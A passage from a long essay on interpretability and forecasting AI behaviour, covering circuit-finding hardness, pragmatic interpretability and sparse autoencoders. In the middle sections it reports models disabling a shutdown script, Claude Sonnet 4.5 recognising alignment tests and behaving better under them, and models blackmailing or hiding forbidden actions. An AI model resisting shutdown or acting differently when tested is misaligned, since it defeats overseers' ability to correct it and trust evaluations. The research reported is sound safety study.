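Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is probably harder, because even checking a proposed circuit may take too long. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look right on a test set often fail elsewhere. They also showed, under the same or related assumptions, that for most of the hard tasks no fast method can find even a good approximation.

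The conjecture FPT ≠ W[1] concerns problems in which one quantity is small. For example, trying every group of *k* people among *n* takes about *n*^*k* steps. If the conjecture is true, some of these problems cannot be solved in a number of steps like 2^*k* × *n*³, which may grow very quickly with *k* but grows only as a fixed power of *n*. Keeping networks shallow and circuits small would then not be enough to make the search manageable.

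These assumptions deserve attention because a related one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), was refuted in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. Under the hypothesis, every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm whose number of steps has an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*.

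None of the hardness results in the table assumes ETH, which would have added an estimate of how long the search takes. NP-hardness rules out fast methods but allows slow ones that are still far better than trying everything. Combined with ETH, the construction from friendships would have shown that finding a small circuit among *N* neurons can take at least about 2^(*c*√*N*) steps for some fixed *c*. That conclusion no longer has a proof. ETH also implied FPT ≠ W[1], so the result for shallow networks has lost some of its support. But as Fortnow points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true.

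The other results are as secure as the belief that P ≠ NP. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), which publishes notes he wrote two years earlier, Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch explains why that belief is better founded than ETH. If one NP-complete problem had a fast method, every problem in NP would have one, which he finds hard to believe. He had no comparable reason to believe ETH or two other hardness conjectures, and all three were refuted in the same month. He now suggests replacing ETH with the weaker conjecture that, for some *c* between 0 and 1, no method solves 3-SAT in about 2^(*n*^*c*) steps.

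The new algorithm will not help anyone find circuits in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store.

The best reply to the hardness results is that they concern worst cases. They show that no fast method works for every network, but the proofs use specially constructed networks, and trained ones might be easier. Engineers regularly solve NP-complete problems with programs called SAT solvers, some of which can handle millions of variables. Researchers can translate the NP-complete circuit tasks into SAT and use the same programs. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow says that, apart from codebreaking, we are running out of real-world problems for which we would still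 need P = NP.

Adolfi and colleagues doubt that circuits in trained networks are easy to find. Existing search methods often return different circuits from one another, or circuits that do not match the model, as one would expect of fast methods applied to a hard problem. Redundancy might make circuits easier to find, because there would be more of them, but researchers would then have several competing explanations of the same behaviour.

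Adolfi and colleagues recommend asking easier questions. One tractable task is to find a circuit that contains at least one essential neuron. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the last removal still works, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. This takes at most one test per neuron. The circuit may include useless parts, but the researcher knows one place where an intervention will break it. A widely used automated method also removes components one by one, which Adolfi and colleagues think explains why the circuits it finds are useful but often neither minimal nor reliable on new inputs.

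The difficulty also depends on a network's design. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) examines the problem of finding the smallest set of inputs that determines a model's answer. When a network processes each input separately and adds up the results, the number of checks needed grows only in proportion to the size of the problem. Once small groups of inputs can interact, the task can be as hard as it is for networks in general. Language models combine words at every layer, so they fall under the harder case. Another common kind of explanation is a small change to the input that would have produced a different answer. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) proves that, if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee even a rough approximation to the best such change for simple neural networks with discrete inputs.

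These theorems all concern finding a particular kind of explanation. A forecaster does not need the smallest circuit if a larger or less exact one predicts well enough.

### Processes without a shortcut

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram argued that many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that no one can work out their outcome much faster than by carrying out every step. His best-known example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells that all update at once. If a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes the colour of its left neighbour. Otherwise, it takes the opposite colour. Starting from a single black cell, the successive rows form a pattern so irregular that Wolfram's software used its central column to generate random numbers. In his view, the only way to learn the colour of the central cell in the millionth row is to compute the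 rows before it. If training is irreducible in the same way, even someone with perfect knowledge of a network and its data could not tell what a training run will produce without running it.

Training is plausibly irreducible, since every update to the weights depends on all the earlier ones. But irreducibility applies to a system's exact state, and its other properties can be easy to predict. Close to half of the first million cells in Rule 30's central column are black, and "about half" would be a sensible forecast for the next million. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld (2004) grouped the cells of similar systems into blocks and looked for simpler rules that the blocks follow. They found such rules even for a system that can carry out any computation, which is as irreducible as a system can be.

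An AI model's loss resembles the share of black cells, and a single weight, which differs from seed to seed, resembles one cell. An ability could resemble either. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that when a model is close to acquiring an ability, chance can determine which of several distinct behaviours it ends up with. In such cases, a forecast made from the training plan alone could at best give a probability for each outcome.

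A related argument is that some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer them for every program, however long it runs. By Rice's theorem, one such question is whether what a program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) uses the theorem to show that, under certain assumptions, reverse engineering a neural circuit is undecidable. However, Rice's theorem is about programs with unlimited memory and time. A language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each token and reads a limited length of text, so in principle someone could test it on every input. The practical obstacle is the amount of work, since with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10^5,000 texts of 1,000 tokens. The theorem becomes more relevant when a model runs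 as an agent with outside storage and no fixed stopping point.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that nobody can predict every decision of a system more intelligent than any human, even if they know its goals. He reasons that a person who could do so could also make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the system. That contradicts the assumption that the system is more intelligent than any human.

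The argument rules out predicting every action, but forecasters rarely need to do that. A weak chess player cannot foresee a strong program's moves, because otherwise they would play as well as it does, but they can be almost certain that it will beat them. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. His proof also leaves out that a developer can run a copy of the system on the same input and see what it does. This requires no understanding of the system, but it works only for inputs the developer can anticipate.

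Statistical forecasts may still be too weak for safety. Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation in a million and has 100 million conversations a day. A developer might predict about 100 incidents a day without being able to say when any of them will happen. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure, and those trials must resemble real use. If a capable model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently, the measured rate will be wrong, and repeating the test will not correct it.

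### Causes outside the weights

Even someone who fully understood a model's network could not predict from it what the developers will do next, because the weights reflect past training and contain no information about future decisions. Biderman and colleagues describe how OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO", and how the company responded by secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more diverse, but the bias in the network remained. Google Photos had labelled Black users as apes, and after years of failed repairs Google switched off its recognition of primates altogether.

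Developers have yet to choose the data, objectives, architectures and training methods for the next generation of models, and may not have thought of some of them yet. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can scientifically predict the future growth of knowledge, because someone who could describe tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. The same argument applies to new training methods.

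AI systems now make some discoveries themselves, and experts have been poor at predicting which. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, under 10 per cent of the problems it had given its system. In 2022 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow thought AI was far from being able to check his informal proofs, and he has now given up predicting what it will prove next.

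Gasarch describes a similar surprise in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). Multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, is the main operation in training a neural network. The time it takes for an *n* × *n* grid grows roughly as *n*^ω, and in October OpenAI lowered the best known value of ω from about 2.37 to 2.25. Gasarch expected either another improvement or a long pause. The following month, OpenAI proved that 2.25 was optimal. He had never considered that outcome, so assigning better probabilities to the other two would not have corrected his forecast. Algorithms of this sort are often faster only on grids far larger than anyone uses, so this one may never affect training. But developers also use AI systems to look for better training methods, and a surprise there could change the next model directly. Forecasting that model in detail would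 require predicting what a research system will invent, which is Yampolskiy's problem again.

Forecasters in other fields deal with unknown decisions by making conditional forecasts. Climate scientists do not know how much carbon dioxide people will emit, so they estimate the warming for each of several emission paths. A developer can likewise ask what a model will become if it is trained on certain data by a certain method. Laboratories already use scaling laws to predict loss in this way, and Biderman and colleagues report using early departures from the prediction to spot problems in a run.

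This reply supports forecasting more than interpretability, since conditional forecasts use the training plan and need nothing from inside the network. Knowledge of a model's internals should help most in predicting the effects of further training, which starts from the model's current weights. A new model usually starts from random weights, so its predecessor can influence it only indirectly, for example through text the older model wrote or through what developers learned from it. Regulators and outside researchers seldom know the training plan, so they can make conditional forecasts only to the extent that developers disclose it.

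## The case for partial understanding, and for studying training

Many interpretability researchers accept much of the sceptics' case but continue their work. Some think incomplete tools are good enough for most of the work that matters. Others think the field has been studying the wrong thing, and that anyone who wants to know what models become should study training itself.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

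Google DeepMind's interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published in December 2025, explains why the team gave up that goal. The team now chooses whatever work seems most likely to make the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) go well, whether or not it involves looking inside a model.

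Ambitious research, including the team's own, had achieved less than the team hoped. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with a significant error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers disable one component, others compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Models now solve problems through long written reasoning, many turns of conversation and calls to outside tools, so researchers have far more computation to explain than in a single prediction. Networks designed to be interpretable, like the sparse ones that Gao's team trained, seem unlikely to become efficient enough for frontier use.

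Nanda and his colleagues think a network has some legible structure that produces the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect how well it performs. Interpretability has made progress on the legible structure but little on the rest. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe models in much the same way, but conclude that explaining them from the bottom up is a mistake. Nanda and his colleagues would rather find out how much they can learn from the legible structure. That may be enough to explain what a model does today, but it is a shakier basis for a forecast, because a rule of thumb that matters little now could matter a great deal after further training.

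The team also lost faith in its old way of measuring progress. For much of 2024 it tried to make sparse autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately from fewer features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a smaller, nonzero error mattered. The researchers learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on readable features would handle unfamiliar text better than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the post appeared, says that autoencoders are good at suggesting new explanations. When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, simpler tools work better.

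### How proxy tasks work

The team starts from a goal that nobody can test yet, which it calls a North Star. One such goal is to stop future models from acting differently when someone is testing them. The researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on current models. They choose it so that success would persuade them they were getting closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and build something more elaborate only if these fail. They explore freely for about two weeks, then look for a task that could confirm what they found. They also keep checking whether progress on the task still means progress toward the goal. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would do very well on a badly chosen benchmark but miss any serious deception.

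Proxy tasks can test explanations as well as tools. In a project the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a base model with a version trained to reason at length. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model drops one line of thought and tries another. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model was also fairly good at reconsidering. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack and that the further training had mostly taught it when to do so. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

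That result suggests that part of an ability can be present before the training that brings it out. The researchers found this by comparing the model before and after training, but a forecaster would have had only the base model and would have needed to know which of its unused abilities the training would draw on.

Another of the team's investigations shows both the value and the limits of simple methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down during a set of maths problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. Once the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. But when the research group Palisade tried the same clarification on other companies' models, some of OpenAI's Codex models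 still occasionally resisted, so the explanation that was right for Gemini did not reliably predict how other models would behave.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its tests

The pragmatists' favourite example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran its existing alignment tests, which measure how often a model does things its developers would not want. The rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

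Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They recorded the activations for a prompt which told the model that it was in a test, and for a matching prompt which told it that it was talking to a real user. The difference between the two gives a direction for "this is a test":

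*v* = *h*(test) − *h*(real user)

They then subtracted this direction while the model was taking the alignment tests:

*h*′ = *h* − α*v*

Here α sets the strength of the change. When the model's suspicion was partly suppressed, it misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better than this one pair of prompts.

The 8% figure depends on *v* containing nothing except awareness of being tested. If *v* also contained something related to good behaviour, subtracting it would cause misbehaviour that the model would never have shown by itself. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened but calls it an important possibility to check. One check would be to subtract *v* where the model has no reason to suspect a test and see whether it misbehaves more there too. The choice of vector also matters, since several vectors stopped the model from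 mentioning tests without making it more willing to blackmail people. So the experiment is good evidence that the 0% figure was wrong, but much weaker evidence that the rate in real use is 8%.

In this case, looking inside a model gave forecasters information that test scores could not. A curve through the scores of successive Claude models would have shown alignment improving to perfection, and any forecast built on it would have started from a mistaken baseline. But nobody predicted the problem by examining an earlier network. Researchers had expected for years that capable models would learn to recognise tests, based on reasoning about what such models could work out rather than on evidence from activations.

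### Anthropic follows

Anthropic's own team moved in the same direction over the following year. Its main project had been to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these work together. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now spends more time on research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing what models do at other levels of detail. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers may catch fewer problems by reading what the models write. Another is that Claude and other systems have directed cyberattacks at real targets and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why.

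Lindsey also wants interpretability to help anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. The team has just made complete understanding a lower priority, so treating forecasting as a near-term aim implies that a partial account of the network is enough to forecast from. That may be true, but so far developers have only said that they need such forecasts, and have yet to show that the tools can provide them.

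Two of the best-equipped teams in the world have changed course, which is some evidence that the original goal is hard, but not that it is impossible. Google DeepMind says it cannot rule out that ambitious work would succeed with more time, and its researchers disagree about how much basic research to do. They want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they take seriously the chance that general AI will arrive in two to five. Someone who expected general AI in fifty years could accept all of their evidence and still continue reverse-engineering.

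Critics think the new approach has its own drawbacks. One commenter on the post argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could never have explained in advance what their theories would be good for. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that interpretability methods add overhead but must compete on the same tasks with methods that don't. The work that wins this competition survives, even though it may not explain anything.

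The team answers that researchers can choose tasks that require understanding, such as finding a goal deliberately hidden in a model or predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues later ran a test much like the second task, and the tools added nothing to what the transcript already showed. The result was disappointing, but the test had a clear question and a measured answer, which is what the pragmatists are asking for.

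### The charge against the single checkpoint

Biderman and colleagues object that both ambitious and pragmatic researchers usually study a model only after its training is over. Most circuit analysis covers a single model, and often a single checkpoint. When researchers find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, they typically don't know whether it also exists in the next size up, in an otherwise identical model trained from another random seed, or in the same model halfway through training. Biderman and colleagues would rather ask why a model developed a behaviour than why it gave a certain answer. An explanation of the training process would apply to every model that the process produces.

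People who study only a finished network can also misjudge what matters in it. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of picture. Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that these neurons damaged the network's performance, although they had seemed a promising place to start because it was easy to see what they did. Two years later, Ranadive and colleagues traced them back through training and found that they were left over from its early stages and no longer served a function. It is just as useful to compare a trained network with one at the very start of training, because sparse autoencoders produce plausible features even from networks whose weights are still random. A plausible feature therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned something.

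Developers tend to train first and repair later. Biderman and colleagues call this habit "fix it in post", a phrase from film-making, and list ways the repairs fail. Safety training can fail when someone fine-tunes the model on harmless data, puts a dangerous request in the past tense, or asks in a language that was rare in the training text. Barez and colleagues add that these failures are not a reason to avoid training models further after the first large run. Flattery and the exploitation of badly designed rewards arise mostly during further training, so researchers need to study that stage as well.

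A theory of training could help developers choose training data that produces the behaviour they want. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession in proportion to their actual share of it. Matching that share in the training pictures does not work, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does. Research on memorisation has made more progress. Researchers can predict which passages a large model will end up memorising more accurately from half-trained copies of it than from smaller, fully trained models, so a training run contains information about its outcome that a smaller finished model lacks. But the researchers concluded that their forecasts were still not good enough, and the problem remains open.

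A related programme, which Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and colleagues call developmental interpretability, looks for the stages a network passes through during training. The researchers suspect that some changes in training resemble phase transitions, such as water freezing. Simple averages fail at such sudden changes, which the researchers hope to describe with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that relates what a model learns to the geometry of its loss. Their measure of a network's effective complexity, the local learning coefficient, can distinguish two models with the same loss. Barez and colleagues describe the programme as mainly seeking to explain how models develop, whereas Biderman and her co-authors also want to forecast the outcome and change it.

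Biderman and colleagues answer four objections, including the view of many engineers that theory is unnecessary while models keep improving without it. Biderman and colleagues agree that trial and error works, but reply that what succeeds at one scale offers limited guidance at the next. They answer the objections that networks are too complex or too random for theory by pointing to scaling laws, and to thermodynamics and genetics, which use statistics to handle random processes.

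A newer objection is that AI systems can do the research themselves, without a theory that people can follow. Biderman and colleagues fear that this would only produce models faster, with failures that nobody understands. They would be right if the automated researchers reported only better training recipes, but developers can also ask them for explanations.

Pragmatists raise the remaining objection, that harm is happening now and safety cannot wait for a science. Biderman and colleagues agree that developers need short-term fixes, but reply that many recurring failures come from relying on them. This reply is fair, but it gives little help to a team that needs results within 18 months, because Biderman and colleagues themselves say the field is still far from a scientific theory of AI.

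Studying training also involves the difficulties of studying a finished model. Researchers still need a way to recognise a mechanism, and it has to work on every checkpoint they compare. If they train a new sparse autoencoder for each checkpoint, a feature may appear or vanish only because autoencoders trained from different random starts can learn different features. AI companies also rarely publish checkpoints from training their largest models, so outside researchers have few to study.

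### The reply from the ambitious side

Leo Gao published his case for complete understanding four days after Google DeepMind's post. His warning about methods that work for unknown reasons applies to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The next model might represent its suspicion that it is being tested in more than one place, and subtracting a single vector would then leave some of that suspicion intact. The tests would show a low rate of misbehaviour, and nobody would know whether that rate was accurate.

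Others on this side dispute the pessimism about progress. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers gave up on individual neurons too early. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. With better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that roughly 90% have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. The jobs that had looked unrelated had mostly grown out of a single original job. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

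Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what someone counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) admires the work but notes that outsiders cannot tell whether it holds for the leading laboratories' unpublished designs. Knowing what each neuron does is also not enough to know what they do together. Still, the "diy" neuron makes sense only to someone who has watched it develop during training, so the strongest new argument for complete understanding relies on studying training.

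Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons on practical tasks, the kind of test that pragmatists favour. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods and needed no training. They also helped to show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested, which are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, appear to hide it instead. A behavioural test could easily miss this difference, which matters for forecasting because hidden knowledge may come back after further training.

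### Where the positions part on the facts

Some of this disagreement is about patience and priorities, and no experiment will settle it. But the hope of forecasting is common ground. As testingthewaters recalls, a founding paper on transformer circuits suggested in 2021 that reverse engineering might help people anticipate the safety problems of models not yet built. Whether it can turns on four matters of fact:

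- Whether networks have understandable parts that recur. Cammarata and Gao are betting that the parts exist, while Hendrycks and Hiscott think that a model's important properties lie in its overall organisation. If the parts differ with every seed and size, what researchers learn from one model will say little about the next.
- Whether internal signs come early enough. Intervening in a training run requires a warning before the behaviour is established, and one that ordinary tests would not have given just as soon.
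- Whether anyone can foresee the effects of further training. Anthropic's team needs this most urgently, and it is where looking inside a model has the best chance of helping.
- Whether analysis can speed up. Gao's team took about a day to interpret each simple circuit by hand. Google DeepMind reports that AI agents can already carry out some investigations, and Cammarata wants them to run experiments in large numbers, but the models they have to explain are improving too.

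## Do networks divide into understandable parts that recur in larger models?

Forecasting from a network's internals assumes that the network has parts people can understand and that similar parts will appear in the next model. Either assumption could hold without the other, since a network could consist entirely of understandable parts that the next training run doesn't reproduce, or of parts that are hard to understand but recur in every run.

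### What sparse autoencoders find

For several years the main tool for finding parts was the sparse autoencoder. Its encoder takes the activations *h* at one place in the model, multiplies them by a table of weights and sets any negative result to zero, which gives *z*, the strength of each feature. To reconstruct *h*, the decoder multiplies each pattern in its dictionary *D* by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which is λ times the sum of the strengths.

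*Methodological disaster zone* explains that the method assumes a network stores at least some of its features as overlapping directions, and is meant to give each feature its own dictionary entry. But training rewards only accuracy and sparsity, and the patterns that score best may differ from those the model uses.

Suppose one pattern is present with strength *a* and the dictionary contains exactly that pattern. If the autoencoder gives it strength *z*, training minimises (*a* − *z*)² + λ*z*, where λ*z* is the penalty, and the minimum is at *z* = *a* − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 disappears. Many newer autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping a fixed number of the strongest features.

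Suppose two concepts usually occur together, each with strength 1, and their patterns are at right angles. Separate dictionary entries for them incur a penalty of 2λ. A single entry that points halfway between them rebuilds the same activations at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors merging two concepts that the model may handle separately. Barez and colleagues list a related fault, absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. They also list features that split into narrower ones, duplicates, and entries that never become active.

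Many features still look convincing. In 2023 Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found thousands of features, including some for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. The model's neurons seemed much harder to interpret. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

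Paulo and Belrose later trained several autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random seed. In one layer of Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, only about 30% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 appeared in more than one run. Many of the features may be artefacts, or the model may have far more features than the dictionary can hold, so that each run finds a different selection. In either case, a feature's absence from one dictionary does not show that the model lacks it.

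Another problem is that features can look meaningful even in untrained networks. Heap and colleagues (2025) found such features when they trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites this work and describes a similar experiment, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions involved, because it tested many places without correcting for chance matches.

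One possible reason is that a random network passes on much of the structure of its input, so a feature for French text may reflect only that some of the input is French. Some features of trained models clearly come from something the model learned, but the usual average scores don't separate them from the rest. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against a stated alternative, with an estimate of uncertainty.

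A reconstruction can also look accurate and still lose a lot of a model's performance. If a model's loss rises from 2.0 to 10.0 when researchers delete a layer's output, but only to 2.2 when they substitute the autoencoder's version, the autoencoder has recovered 97.5% of the lost performance. But reducing the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 may take several times as much computing power in training. Studying a circuit means inserting several autoencoders at once, and Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting even one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

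The features also didn't help much in practice. In its 2025 tests, Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages. A simple classifier trained on the raw activations did almost perfectly, even on kinds of messages that weren't in its training data. Classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse.

### What circuit tracing and sparse training add

Circuit tracing uses methods related to sparse autoencoders and shares many of their faults, but it has had successes beyond the Dallas circuit. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse, it picked possible rhymes for the end of a line before it began writing it. When it read a description of a patient, it activated features for a likely diagnosis that it had not mentioned, and these influenced which symptom it suggested asking about next. Nobody could have been sure of either step from the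 model's answers alone.

So the method can find real parts, though it gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts. The researchers chose which prompts to try, and the success rate may be lower for long, messy tasks. A forecaster concerned with one particular ability needs the method to work on that ability, and it may not.

Gao's team trained networks with almost all their weights at zero and found that a network can have small, clear circuits if training forces it to. Larger sparse networks offered a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the team had trouble keeping networks interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and commercial models have many billions. The experiment also doesn't show whether ordinary networks have equally clear parts that people have failed to recognise.

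### Cammarata's alternative to superposition

Nick Cammarata thinks networks do divide into understandable parts that recur in larger models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers should study a network's own neurons and circuits directly, without first using a second network to untangle them. His argument partly retracts earlier work with Chris Olah. They found the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition, and he now believes they misread it.

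Cammarata describes superposition as a second principle of learning, which is supposed to take over when a network runs short of neurons. The network then uses the same neuron to represent unrelated things, instead of grouping related ones together. It could do this in many almost equally good ways, so we would learn almost nothing from a list of what one neuron responds to.

In his view, there is only ordinary learning. He uses the term "recursive generalization" for the way a neuron expands from one job into neighbouring ones. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) illustrates this with a neuron that first detects yellow rapeseed flowers. It spreads to other yellow things, to round things and to animals in flower fields, and eventually responds to broccoli. The pairing of flowers and broccoli looks arbitrary to anyone who has not followed these steps.

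The two explanations have different consequences for forecasting. If a network packs concepts together arbitrarily, knowing what a neuron responds to now doesn't help predict what it will respond to later. If neurons instead start responding to concepts related to the ones they already represent, a forecaster might be able to guess which concept a neuron will add next, though this would still be hard because every neuron has many related concepts it could add.

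Cammarata's evidence starts with InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier used in much early interpretability research. One of its neurons famously responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. With better tools, his team concluded that it detects a V shape. The pointed face of a fox and a V-shaped jet of water also activate it, and round objects push it in the opposite direction. According to 高, the older tools misled people because they built an artificial image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The training pictures contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images whatever the neuron detected.

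The other classic case was a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought that the feature was stored there in a form that later neurons could recover. When Cammarata re-examined the circuit, he found that no later neuron reads that combination. His team now thinks that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, including both dogs and cars. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the kind that superposition requires.

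Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, because reinterpreting two cases could not show that a whole network is legible. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He blames this mainly on design problems that made the later layers overflow. He kept the model's size and training data the same but applied changes that engineers had since invented to help deep layers learn. In the new network, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Versions that differed 300-fold in size were all broadly legible. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one had several for different kinds of car.

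Cammarata also reportedly cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, each of the 10 should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Instead, each had a broader but still recognisable function. One neuron for curves and rings replaced about ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This last experiment is a weaker test than it seems. Concepts can overlap in a network with little interference only if they seldom occur together. Curves and edges occur in most pictures, often close together, so the superposition hypothesis does not clearly predict that a network would make them overlap. A fairer test would use a layer that has to store thousands of rare facts, and language models store many such facts.

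For language models, Cammarata relies on the audit of Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. His figure of roughly 90% of neuron sides with one main job comes from this audit. He also estimates that about 7% have two related jobs and that his team does not yet understand 2–4%. He says that models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, gave similar results, and he refers readers to a companion paper for the details.

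Somebody has to judge whether two of a neuron's jobs are related, and a determined reader can find a connection between almost any two concepts, which is the salmon problem again. Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, allow a stricter test. If a neuron spread from "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", the checkpoints should show these steps in that order. Cammarata says this holds everywhere he has looked.

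### What the companion paper measured

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) tested the claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its neurons belong to small groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model has 35 billion parameters, which makes it much smaller than the trillion-parameter models in the essay.

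The team first tested how many neurons matter at any moment. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Next they traced what activates each neuron and which later neurons use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron's main role concerned Colorado, and a rare second role concerned tornadoes.

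Then AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the passages it had to reject were random text, which is easier to reject than text on a similar subject. When the team switched a neuron off, replacing its strong activations with ones predicted from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The researchers could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something causal, because a merely plausible label would seldom lead to such strong firing.

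Tigges and colleagues' descriptions of neurons work best when the neurons fire strongly, and they say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated jobs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), by other researchers, reports much the same. It compares neurons with the features of transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what an MLP layer does to its input. It finds that a neuron's strongest activations can have as clear a meaning as a transcoder's features, but that over its whole range a single neuron responds to a mixture of things. A model that runs on only its strongest neurons gives output closer to the original model's than one that runs on transcoders, even though transcoders rebuild the layer's activations more accurately. Transcoders are better at picking out very specific patterns, such as particular pairs of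 words.

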